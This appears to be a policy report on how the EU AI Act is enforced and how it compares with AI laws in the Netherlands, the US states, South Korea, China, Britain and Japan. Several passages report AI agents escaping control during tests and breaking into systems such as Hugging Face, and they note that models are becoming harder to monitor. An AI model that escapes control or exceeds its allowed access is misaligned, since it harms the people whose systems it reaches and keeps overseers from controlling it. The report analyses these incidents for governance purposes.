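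The Commission can hire outside experts for this work. It must consider whether they have had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months, but such a contract does not automatically exclude them. A stricter rule might leave too few candidates. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, says that few independent people are qualified to assess frontier models.

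The regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission needs only preliminary evidence of an infringement. This emergency power could stop a dangerous release, but a provider might argue that its duties had not yet begun, since lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models in testing. A provider could also challenge the power itself, because the Commission based the regulation mainly on Articles 92 and 101, and neither mentions emergency measures.

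### What a fine would cost

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum therefore applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €200 million, it equals 7.5% of turnover. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum is €900 million, or about eleven days of sales.

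News reports can easily confuse this fine with the much larger one for prohibited practices.

| Worldwide turnover | Maximum for breaking the rules on models (3% or €15 million) | Maximum for a prohibited practice (7% or €35 million) |
|---|---|---|
| €30 billion | €900 million | €2.1 billion |
| €200 million | €15 million | €35 million |

The Brussels Times correctly gives the 7% figure for the December 2026 ban on AI-generated sexual images, but that figure would not apply to a case about whether OpenAI or Anthropic managed systemic risk properly.

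Actual fines may be far below the maximum. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and take account of promises the company made under the Code of Practice. Basing the maximum on the previous year's turnover also favours companies that grow quickly. If a company's sales have since doubled, 3% of the old figure is 1.5% of the new one. Christoph notes that other EU laws have higher ceilings, at 4% of turnover under the GDPR and 6% under the Digital Services Act.

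Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The company can challenge a fine in the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

### Taking a harmful product off the market

Article 93 gives the Commission, on paper, the power to remove general-purpose models from the market. The Rathenau Instituut recommended such a power with applications in mind, but one model may run inside thousands of applications. If the Commission withdrew a model because it helped attackers write malicious software, hospitals and schools that used it for harmless work would lose it too. The Commission therefore has good reason to try every milder measure first.

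The power also depends on the provider's cooperation. The Commission cannot switch off a model on a provider's servers, so it has to rely on the threat of a fine. Even a willing provider can do little about an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

Cases may well end in a settlement. A provider can offer to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make the promise binding and close the case. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can end an investigation by changing their behaviour without a formal finding that they broke the law. A settlement could improve safety much sooner than a court case, but the Commission might accept a vague promise. It can reopen proceedings if the provider breaks its promise, if it gave misleading information or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

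### Who does the work

At the end of July, a Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams. The AI safety team had 38 people, the regulation and compliance team had 34, and the other four teams had the remaining 73. Stan reported 36 people in the evaluation unit, which is probably the same group as the AI safety team.

The Commission has proposed 38 more enforcement posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. The think tank Pour Demain wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. Even if all 38 recruits joined the safety and compliance teams, those teams together would have 110 people. They would also have more work, because the Omnibus made the AI Office responsible for many finished AI systems as well as models.

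The nearest comparison is the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act against large online platforms, whose main duties under that law began in August 2023. Within months, the Commission had opened proceedings against X, and cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta followed. It imposed no fines in the first year, so by that standard four months without a fine under the AI Act is normal. Christoph points out, though, that the platform team had more staff, as well as years of experience with competition cases.

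Britain's AI Security Institute tests models but does not regulate them. It had examined Anthropic's Mythos model by May 2026, when the Commission was still asking for access. The Commission now has legal powers that the institute lacks, but it has not yet shown publicly that it can run a comparable test.

Outside scientists provide some of the missing expertise. The scientific panel has 60 independent members, who can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model and ask the Commission to demand information from its provider. The Commission can also appoint them as evaluators without a separate selection procedure. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, Virkkunen called the panel together on 9 October to discuss AI agents that had escaped control. The AI Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead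 scientific adviser.

The AI Office also needs tips from outside, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes three ways to send them. Anyone can use a complaint tool to report providers of AI systems that the AI Office supervises. Businesses that build on someone else's model can complain about the model's provider through a separate channel. People who work with providers can use a whistleblower tool, which may be the most valuable of the three for the gravest risks because only insiders are likely to know that a company ignored a bad test result before a release.

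National authorities are responsible for most other AI systems. The day after enforcement began, the Commission was still reminding member states to designate these authorities properly and give them adequate resources. Legislators had already complained about delays in setting them up.

Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, compared three ways of organising this work. A new agency can hire AI specialists but takes a long time to create. An existing regulator is ready sooner and knows its own field, but may neglect others. They preferred the third option, a team of AI experts inside an existing regulator. They thought the Bundesnetzagentur, now Germany's coordinator, had a suitably broad remit but might lack AI expertise.

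### The first requests

Sources differ on when the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, gives 24 August 2026, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more credible because Mätzler dealt with the requests directly and 29 August was a Saturday.

Mondaq describes two groups of recipients. The first group, which the Commission did not name, was developers of some of the most advanced models. They had to answer questions about security, independent testing and how they monitor models after release. The second group was more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. They had to supply the summaries and explain how they comply with copyright law. Some may not have broken any rules yet, since models that were already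 on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The requests were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company does not have to reply to a simple request from the AI Office about an AI system. It would be risky to assume the same about a model, because Article 91 requires the provider to supply the information and Article 101 allows a fine if it does not.

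The summer's break-ins led the Commission to send OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that it had done so on Friday 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Bloomberg's unnamed sources placed the questions about the incidents in October. They may have meant an earlier letter, but Virkkunen's account is on the record and gives an exact day.

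The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which cases had affected Europe. According to Uuk, it also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices since then, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies did not always know what their own agents were doing. Anthropic, for example, identified three break-ins by its own models only when it reviewed more than 140,000 test runs after the attack on Hugging Face, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. A duty to report incidents quickly is of limited use if the company doesn't notice them.

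At the start of December the Commission was still studying the replies and had not opened the formal proceedings that Bloomberg's sources expected.

The Commission can also use other laws. On 2 December, the first day of the ban on AI-generated sexual images, it used the Digital Services Act to question Google, Apple and Meta about "nudification" apps on their services. An app store can remove hundreds of such apps, whereas a case under the AI Act has to deal with each provider separately.

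### Whether to talk or to punish

The European Commission describes technical talks with providers as the AI Office's "first tool of choice". It told companies that this would not change in August 2026, and that it might use its formal powers where talks were not enough. This approach suits a small office. Engineers may explain a weakness more openly in a meeting than in a letter their lawyers have checked, and a company that fixes a problem voluntarily has no reason to spend years in court.

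Novelli and colleagues warned that wealthy providers could use legal challenges to delay the strictest rules. Zalando and Amazon had already gone to court over their classification under the Digital Services Act.

Civil society groups want the Commission to move faster. Before the powers took effect, researchers and campaigners told Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Virkkunen in a letter that the rules would lose credibility without penalties in suitable cases. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. She wanted the AI Office to focus on the few companies with the most capable models, perhaps starting with cyber risks. She also warned against neglecting biological weapons and loss of control just because no visible "warning shot" had occurred.

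A second open letter went to the EU's heads of government in November. Uuk reports that its supporters included The Future Society, two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They asked the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify companies' claims about their computing use and test results, since the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations.

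The request for verification is the stronger of the two. A large fine in the first months might have deterred other companies, but a court could also have overturned it if the Commission had acted before it understood the incidents. Independent checks don't carry that risk, and they are clearly needed. The AI Office had been talking to providers for a year when the break-ins happened, yet it still heard about some incidents from journalists. Hardwareluxx, citing Euronews, reports that the Commission found the information OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient.

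The US government objects to EU action against American technology companies of all kinds. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under the Digital Markets Act in July 2026, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American firms and threatened it with severe consequences. Bloomberg expects formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic to increase the tension. Most of the leading AI developers are American, so almost any important case under the AI Act will look like an attack on American business, even though the same duties apply to France's Mistral.

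No public evidence shows that American pressure has delayed a case under the AI Act, and the Google fine suggests that the Commission will accept some conflict. American opinion is divided. Virkkunen said that several US states were investigating the incidents too, and the Financial Times, as summarised by Uuk, reported that voters' worries about AI helped the Democrats win both chambers of Congress in November. Still, trade threats could influence decisions that the public never sees, such as whether to open a case or how large a fine to propose.

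### How to tell whether enforcement works

The number of fines will be a poor guide to how well enforcement is working. If there are none, companies may be obeying the law, or the AI Office may not have looked hard enough.

The training summaries are an easy early test of enforcement, because anyone can check whether a company has published one. More than 30 companies had not done so in August 2026. If most of them still have not a year later, and the Commission has neither accepted their reasons nor penalised them, it will be hard to believe that the Commission can enforce more difficult duties.

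For the gravest risks, the best evidence about enforcement would be an evaluation with full access to a leading model. The evaluators could compare their results with the company's own report. Close agreement would justify some trust in self-assessment. If the evaluators found a dangerous ability that the company had missed, enforcement should be judged by whether the company fixed the problem before many people could exploit it. A year or two without any such evaluation would suggest that the AI Office lacks the staff or the will to do one.

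Other signs of improving enforcement would be that companies find and report incidents before journalists do, and that the AI Office reacts sooner. The detailed questions of 6 November came more than three months after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and AI companies may release a new model in that time.

The OpenAI and Anthropic cases could end in binding commitments instead of fines. That would be a good result if the commitments were public and specific, such as a limit on agents' internet access during tests and a right for outsiders to check compliance. A general commitment to strengthen safeguards would give the Commission nothing definite to enforce.

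## National strategies and laws compared

The AI Act applies throughout the EU, but governments inside and outside the EU also publish their own strategies, which state aims and spending, or pass their own laws, which impose duties that an authority can enforce. The six checks apply to both. For a law, they cover what companies must do and who can make them do it. For a strategy, they cover what the government has promised to do, with how much money and by when. A strategy can name all eleven hazards and still fail the fourth and fifth checks, because companies can ignore it without breaking the law.

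### From the Dutch scan to Dutch policy

In the Netherlands, a technology assessment directly informed national policy. In April 2023, parliament asked for an overall vision on new AI products. In January 2024, a month after the Rathenau Instituut published its scan of generative AI, three members of the government sent parliament *The government-wide vision on Generative AI of the Netherlands*.

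The vision touches on all eleven hazards and cites the scan on several. For example, it repeats the institute's concerns that a chatbot could work out a user's moods and thoughts from a conversation, and that market power can turn into political influence. It covers emotional dependence and loss of control only briefly, mentioning that automated contact may make people lonelier and that AI systems might pursue goals "more or less autonomously" in harmful ways.

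The Dutch government was more confident in existing rules than the institute was. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands formulates vision to address risks of GenAI* reported the institute's warning that policies might fall short near the top, but the government's vision put it in a footnote. The main text of the vision accepted that there might be gaps, but called policies written for older kinds of AI "largely appropriate". The institute had recommended a full evaluation of the relevant laws against each hazard, but the government described the laws at length without testing them in this way.

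The table compares the institute's five recommendations with what the government planned.

| Rathenau Instituut's recommendation | Plan in the 2024 vision |
|---|---|
| Make it possible to take harmful applications off the market | Rely on the AI Act, and appoint Dutch supervisors through a national law |
| Make legal frameworks fit for the future | Keep monitoring whether laws such as copyright and the GDPR are sufficient |
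| Invest in international AI policy | Argue for audits of advanced models before release, and for rules on publishing model weights |
| Set an agenda for socially responsible AI | Fund the GPT-NL language model, and have a government team develop tools for testing AI |
| Encourage public debate | Hold public dialogues, including sessions run by the Rathenau Instituut |

The match is close, but the scan did not cause all of it. The government had committed the money for GPT-NL in November 2023, before the scan appeared. For several of the new plans, the government promised only to explore ideas, such as an expert team that could advise ministers quickly. It had no funding yet for some of these ideas and left the decision to the next government.

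The vision created no duties for AI developers. The government regarded the AI Act as the main legal framework, and because the Act harmonises the EU market, a member state has little room to add its own product rules. The government could still set rules for its own staff. Central government organisations may not use a generative AI tool without a contract if doing so risks breaking the law, unless the provider and user can demonstrate compliance. They must also assess the risks to privacy and fundamental rights before each new use.

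Timing was the weakest part of the plan. The government reported that the computing used to train generative models was growing fourfold each year and that the models' efficiency was improving by a factor of 2.5, which together amount to a tenfold increase every year. Yet the vision's timetable for implementing the AI Act, including appointing supervisors, ran until 2027.

### The Dutch position in 2025 and 2026

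Member states were supposed to name supervisors for the AI Act by August 2025. The Dutch government had said in 2024 that it wanted to be a European leader in regulating AI. In June 2026 the Netherlands still had not appointed any supervisors, according to Security.NL's *Staatssecretaris*. State Secretary Aerdts told parliament that this left a "vacuum", since some of the Act's rules already applied. For example, the Act banned certain manipulative systems, but no Dutch authority was responsible for enforcing the ban.

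Dutch governments have otherwise kept supporting the Act. In a letter published by the lower house of parliament in December 2025, the cabinet agreed with its foreign policy advisers that the EU should keep the AI Act and its laws on online platforms and digital markets (Tweede Kamer, 2025). It wanted to simplify the rules without compromising their aims. It saw the number of large companies that had signed the Code of Practice as evidence that EU rules can set standards elsewhere. It also wanted Europe to present itself abroad as an investor in reliable AI, not mainly as a regulator.

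This change of emphasis continued in 2026. In July, the Dutch government (2026) published an international AI strategy focused on diplomacy, partnerships and European computing capacity. On 6 November, the cabinet adopted a new general vision, summarised in Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet kiest voor AI die Nederland vooruithelpt* (2026). The vision aims to keep access to the best technology, steer AI in line with public values and help Dutch AI companies grow. The cabinet expects to publish a plan for computing infrastructure in early 2027.

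The cabinet has also promised to study the idea of a Dutch AI safety institute, which would help to recognise new risks in time, but it has not yet committed to creating one. The institute could be the most useful part of the new vision for dealing with the most serious risks, because a country cannot judge a company's safety claims without people who can test models.

Such an institute might have caught an official forecast that later looked doubtful. In December 2024 the Dutch security services concluded that AI capable of taking control over people was not yet a threat to national security, and that the chance of this changing was very small. They expected the danger to come mainly from people who deliberately misuse AI. In September 2026 the Dutch senator Nicolaï asked whether the OpenAI break-ins had changed this assessment, and which authority could stop an AI system that becomes dangerous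 without any hostile person or state behind it (*Vragen van het lid Nicolaï*, 2026). The break-ins showed that AI can cause security incidents nobody intended, though they did not prove the services wrong about AI taking control over people.

### Germany and Spain

Other European strategies concentrate on investment too. Germany adopted its AI strategy in 2018, updated it in 2020 and planned to spend €5 billion by 2025. Its strategy covers discrimination, privacy, working conditions and the environment, and the labour ministry set up an observatory to study AI at work. The strategy predates ChatGPT and offers little on emotional attachment to chatbots, biological weapons or loss of control over AI.

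Spain's 2024 strategy came with €1.5 billion in funding. It addresses market power by financing public language models in Spanish and the country's other official languages, and it addresses the environmental burden through more sustainable computing. Spain created a dedicated AI supervisory agency in 2023, before the AI Act was final, which gave it a head start on enforcement over the Netherlands, even though both countries are subject to the same Act.

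### California, New York and Illinois

The United States has no general federal law on AI safety, so its binding rules for the most capable models come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. By the Commission's formula, a model trained on 36 trillion tokens would need about 460 billion parameters to reach California's threshold. The full duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

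SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers all three of the gravest hazards, since the model must contribute to the harm by giving expert help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, by carrying out a cyber attack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

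A large developer must:

- publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and follow it;
- publish a report on each new model by the time of release, including how far outsiders took part in the tests;
- regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

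California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

SB 53 goes further than the AI Act in two ways. First, a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a large enough model, so its duties do not depend on placing anything on the market. SB 53 therefore clearly covers a model that only the company's own staff use, whereas lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act does. Second, a Californian developer must publish its framework, apart from details such as trade secrets, while signatories of the EU Code publish summaries only where necessary.

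California requires less than the EU in other respects. Companies set their own limits under both SB 53 and the EU Code, but only the Code requires them to stop if the risk is unacceptable. SB 53 requires a company to say whether it uses outside evaluators, but not to use any. It also defines critical safety incidents narrowly. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that reveals a materially greater catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report it under SB 53. The EU Code requires companies to report serious cyber attacks within five days.

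New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's model closely. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits every year from 2028, and California also passed laws on AI auditing in 2026. Yearly audits would catch a company that does not follow its own framework. They are less suited to judging a particular release, because a company may launch several models between audits. If the company wrote the standard that the auditors apply, passing the audit may show only that it met a weak standard.

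Supporters of the state laws argue that disclosure places little burden on companies, lets the public, investors and employees hold them to their commitments, and gives legislators evidence for stricter rules later. Opponents say that companies should not have to follow a different law in each state, and that the safety of advanced AI is a federal matter. The California and New York laws are similar, which weakens the first objection, but Congress could still pass a single standard.

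### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It combines support for the industry with duties for high-impact uses, generative AI and very large models. The strictest safety duties start at 10²⁶ FLOP, as in California, although the government can add other conditions. Developers of these models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, have a system for dealing with accidents, and report the results to the science ministry. The law is written for businesses that supply AI or use it in their products and services, so it is doubtful whether it covers a model that a company uses only internally.

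The ministry can investigate and order a company to correct a breach, but the maximum fine is 30 million won, less than €20,000. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A large developer would barely notice such a fine, so the law depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the government. The argument for this approach is that South Korea wants to grow its own AI industry, and companies need time to learn what a new law requires.

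China regulates AI services regardless of model size. Its rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. They exclude models that companies develop or use without offering them to the public. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. In practice, this resembles the permit system that the Rathenau Instituut suggested for the EU.

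China also sets numerical limits, which the EU Code does not. Under a technical standard for these services, a provider tests its model on at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a separate set it should answer. The last limit prevents a model from passing by refusing almost everything.

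These numbers show that a public authority can set common limits, but they mostly measure things other than the gravest hazards. The tests cover content, including discrimination, privacy and political speech, and the rules require output to reflect "core socialist values". A European government could copy the method without the list of forbidden subjects. China addresses loss of control and biological weapons mainly through voluntary guidance. Companies that break the binding rules can have their service suspended and be fined under China's cybersecurity and data laws.

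Some of these countries also regulate the harm that companion chatbots can do to their users, which the AI Act largely misses. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. If the company knows that a user is a child, the chatbot must suggest a break at least every three hours. Users who suffer harm can sue. China also has rules on humanlike chatbots. Its regulator's first draft in December 2025 proposed a reminder after two hours of continuous use. A reminder may do little for someone who is already dependent on a chatbot, but the EU requires only that users know they are talking to a machine.

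### Testing and promises instead of duties

Britain has no law on the most capable models. It relies on its AI Security Institute, which tests them by agreement with the companies. This avoids arguments about when a legal duty begins, and the institute can change its tests as soon as a new danger appears. But a company can refuse to cooperate, and the institute cannot stop the release of a model it finds dangerous, so the arrangement works best with companies that already want to be careful.

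Japan passed a law in 2025 to promote AI research and use. The law lists crime, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement as possible results of misuse. Companies are expected to cooperate with the government, which can investigate harmful cases and give advice, but the law contains no fines. The Japanese government fears that strict rules would hold back a country that already uses little AI, and points out that criminal, privacy and copyright law still apply. Relying on those laws is reasonable for fraud or copying but weaker for a biological attack, because punishment comes only after the harm is done.

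The White House chose a voluntary approach as well. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump, as NDTV Profit and the Associated Press reported. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. A voluntary accord can start at once and include companies that resist regulation, such as Meta, which signed this one after refusing to sign the EU's Code of Practice. But a company under commercial pressure could break its promises, and nobody could enforce them in court.

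### What the US midterms changed

In November 2026 the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts that the first effect will be closer scrutiny of AI companies, because from January 2027 Democrats will run the committees that can summon witnesses and demand documents. Democratic committee leaders in the House have already asked five leading AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of noticing them. That deadline is shorter than most in the EU Code, but complying with it is voluntary for now.

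Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate committee responsible for technology, wants enforceable safety standards, mandatory incident reports and independent audits before release. The audits would give the United States a check that the AI Act lacks, since the Code lets a company skip outside evaluators in some cases. A separate draft by Representative Lori Trahan would make developers liable when an AI system causes harm through conduct that would be illegal for a person.

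These proposals may not become law soon. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto them. Democrats also disagree, with some preferring technical standards and others a licence like a bank's. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"* (2026) adds that the president keeps his existing tools, including a June 2026 order for a voluntary framework with the leading developers. Congress can hinder agencies by withholding money, but it cannot easily replace his policy with its own.

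The elections' larger effect is to make it unlikely that Congress will stop states from regulating AI, a step known as preemption. The administration and some Republicans have pushed for this. In the summer of 2025, 99 senators voted to remove one such proposal from a budget bill. A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed that December, as Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* recounts. Democrats generally want federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, so a third attempt now has little chance in Congress.

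The president can still act without Congress. His administration has a Justice Department task force for AI litigation, which may challenge state laws in court. *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025) argues that an executive order alone cannot override state laws. These laws are fairly safe from Congress, but courts could still strike them down.

WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) predicts that Democrats will also look into the federal body that tests AI models. The government has renamed it twice since it began as the US AI Safety Institute, and legislators may ask whether changes in its staff and leadership have weakened it. A strong federal testing body would make both the accord and the state laws more credible, because someone other than an AI developer would know what the developer's models can do.

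The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, does not take the elections as a mandate for stricter rules. In *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, it notes that AI-generated disinformation again failed to disrupt an American election, despite many warnings, and concludes that companies, civil society and voters can deal with false content better than a government that decides what is true. The lack of disruption is some evidence that the danger was overstated, though it is weak evidence about fraud or slower effects on what people believe.

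Many local voters supported limits on data centres, and 21 measures passed in Ohio alone. Some were outright bans, while others only required approval or changed planning rules. The Cato Institute accepts such local decisions but opposes a national ban. These measures address the environmental burden more directly than the EU's reporting duties, although a company can build elsewhere instead.

### The rules side by side

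The table applies the six checks to cyber attack, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. The EU entries include the Code of Practice. "US states" means California, New York and Illinois, and where their laws differ, the cell names the state.

| Check | EU | US states | South Korea | China | Britain and Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the hazard named? | Yes, all three | California: yes, all three | Only in general terms | Mostly in voluntary guidance | Britain tests for them; Japan's law names misuse in general |
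| Is the model in scope? | Above 10²⁵ FLOP, or designated | California: above 10²⁶ FLOP, with full duties only above $500 million in revenue | From 10²⁶ FLOP, with possible further conditions | Any service offered to the public | Britain: if the company agrees |
| Does the duty apply in time? | Disputed before release | California: from the start of training; New York: law starts in 2027 | Throughout the model's life, but internal use is doubtful | Before public launch, not for internal use | No duty, though Britain often tests before release |
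| Is it strong enough? | Company sets the limit and must not exceed it | California: company sets and publishes the limit; Illinois: yearly audits from 2028 | Company assesses and reduces risk | Fixed pass marks, mainly for content | No binding limit |
| Can authorities enforce it? | Fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; few expert staff | California: up to $1 million per violation; New York: up to $3 million for repeats | Fines below €20,000, suspended at first | Suspension of the service and fines | No fines for unsafe models |
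| Can the rules change in time? | Commission can change the threshold | State legislatures can amend them; federal lawsuits are possible | Government can change the threshold by decree | Regulators can issue new rules | Britain can change its tests at any time |

The EU's rules are the most demanding overall for a model that is on sale, and carry by far the largest fines of those that regulate catastrophic risk. But rules elsewhere can be stricter in some cases. For example, if an American company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and uses it only to write code for its own researchers, California requires the company to assess the catastrophic risks, while the AI Act may not apply. By contrast, if a smaller company sells a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP that is unusually good at biology, the EU presumes that the model poses systemic risk, but it is below the thresholds in California and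 South Korea.

A company that operates in all of these jurisdictions has to follow all of their laws, so the laws can fill some of each other's gaps. For example, EU officials could read the framework that California requires a company to publish, compare it with the version the company sent them, and ask about any differences. This only helps with companies that fall under both laws.

### What no country can do alone

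In 2024 the Dutch government acknowledged that the Netherlands could not regulate some problems by itself, including the development of unsafe AI abroad and the poor conditions of people who help to train models in other countries. It also expected Dutch organisations to remain dependent on a few American suppliers. Aerdts has since argued, according to Security.NL, that this dependence does not prevent the Netherlands or the EU from regulating AI. They can still pass laws, but enforcing them is harder if hospitals and ministries cannot do without those suppliers' products.

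A country has the most control over a foreign model when the developer wants to sell it there. The country can then require tests and block the product if the developer refuses. If the developer does not sell there, the country loses this leverage, but criminals abroad can still use the model to attack its power grid. An unreleased model can also harm the country by accident, since an agent that escapes from a test in California can reach a server in Rotterdam within seconds.

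Open-weight models are even harder for one country to control. If the Netherlands banned one, people could still get it from a foreign site, but Dutch researchers could no longer legally study its weaknesses. A single country can prepare for the consequences, for instance by protecting its networks and controlling the sale of dangerous biological materials. To prevent release, the Dutch government wanted international rules on publishing the weights of large models, and audits before release.

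The Council of Europe's convention on AI is the first legally binding international agreement on the subject. It obliges governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law against the risks of AI. The Dutch cabinet wants as many countries as possible to join. The convention is fully compatible with the AI Act, so it changes little inside the EU, but elsewhere it could lead to new national laws on discrimination or surveillance. It binds states, not companies, and sets no technical limits for the most capable models.

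EU leaders are also trying again for a global agreement. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, they hope Trump's weaker position after the midterms will help. Virkkunen is seeking an agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Von der Leyen sees an opening in Congress but expects the work to take time. Congress cannot conclude a treaty without the president, so the elections may improve the climate for talks before they lead to a treaty text.

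Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and in their November open letter, European campaigners asked EU leaders to support it. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which governments set up after the 2008 financial crisis to coordinate their rules for banks. That board helps regulators agree on standards and warn each other of trouble, though it cannot force any country to act. A similar body for AI could have given European officials a full account of the summer's break-ins without waiting for the companies or the press. It could also develop common test methods, so that countries would judge a model by the same definition of danger.

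Such coordination would not stop a government that wanted its companies to take greater risks. Countries would need a binding agreement and a way to detect breaches. They could start with large training runs, because these need thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies design and manufacture. The Netherlands has unusual influence because almost all the machines that print the most advanced chips are made there. Inspectors could count chips and check how much computing a company reports using, but they would find it much harder to monitor a small model copied from a large one, or software that makes an existing model more capable.

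## How fast the rules can change, and in which direction

AI companies can release a new model every few months. Whether the rules keep up depends on which ones have to change. The European Commission can change some of them itself, but others need the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments.

### Six ways to update the rules

The Commission can issue guidelines without a vote in Parliament or the Council. Guidelines explain the Act but cannot add duties to it, and they can be slow to arrive. The Commission began consulting on the high-risk rules on 6 June 2025 and promised final guidelines on classification by the end of 2026.

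The AI Office must review the Code of Practice at least every two years. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve codes through a formal legal act, so a new version now only needs to be assessed as adequate. This saves a step, but companies can still refuse to sign it.

A delegated act lets the Commission change specified details of a law unless Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission can use one to change the computing threshold, add or remove high-risk uses, or require outside checks for more systems. Under the final text of the Omnibus, published by the Council of the European Union (2026), Parliament and the Council have three months to object and can extend this by another three. Before that period starts, the Commission needs time to gather evidence and write the act. It can add a high-risk use only within the eight existing areas of Annex III, and only if the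 use is at least as risky as those already listed. To remove one, it must show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that people's overall protection will not fall.

Technical standards take longer. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and legislators were still complaining of delays in July 2026.

Reviews are the fifth route. *Article 112* of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to check the lists of banned and high-risk uses once a year. By 2 August 2028 it must also consider new areas for the high-risk list, changes to the transparency duties, and whether the AI Office needs more powers or staff. A review of the whole Act is due a year later, and a review of its enforcement is due by August 2031. Reviews do not change the rules by themselves. The 2028 reviews will also come early, because the high-risk rules for uses such as hiring will have applied for only eight months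 by then, and those for products will start on the day the reviews are due.

Everything else takes a full amendment, which the Commission proposes and Parliament and the Council must both adopt. This is the only way to ban a practice, add a new area to Annex III or change the exclusion for testing before release.

The Dutch government's 2024 figures on training compute and efficiency together amount to a tenfold increase a year. The last column shows how far training would advance at that rate over each of these periods.

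| Route | Time | Growth in effective training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated act, objection period only | 3 to 6 months | 2 to 3 times |
| Amendment, in the case of the Omnibus | 8 months | 5 times |
| Yearly review of the lists | 12 months | 10 times |
| Guidelines on high-risk systems, from consultation to promised final version | 19 months | Nearly 40 times |
| Review of the Code of Practice | Up to 24 months | 100 times |
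| Technical standards | More than 3 years | More than 1,000 times |
| A new law, in the case of the original Act | 3 years and 3 months | Nearly 2,000 times |

These figures measure what goes into training, so they are only a proxy for capability. A model with ten times the effective compute is not ten times as dangerous. The rate may also have changed since 2024. The comparison matters more for some hazards than others. As models improve, a test of whether they can help someone make biological weapons can go out of date within a year, but a ban on sex discrimination in hiring does not.

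The Commission can sometimes deal with a new danger without changing a rule, by designating a single general-purpose model as posing systemic risk.

### The first yearly review

The European Commission sent its first review of the two lists to Parliament and the Council on 20 May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act came into force. The review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), draws on the views of member states, 547 responses to a public consultation, and 3,791 incidents from a database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The database collects incidents worldwide from public sources, mainly press coverage. The incidents used in the review date from January 2024 to May 2025, so the newest were almost a year old when it appeared.

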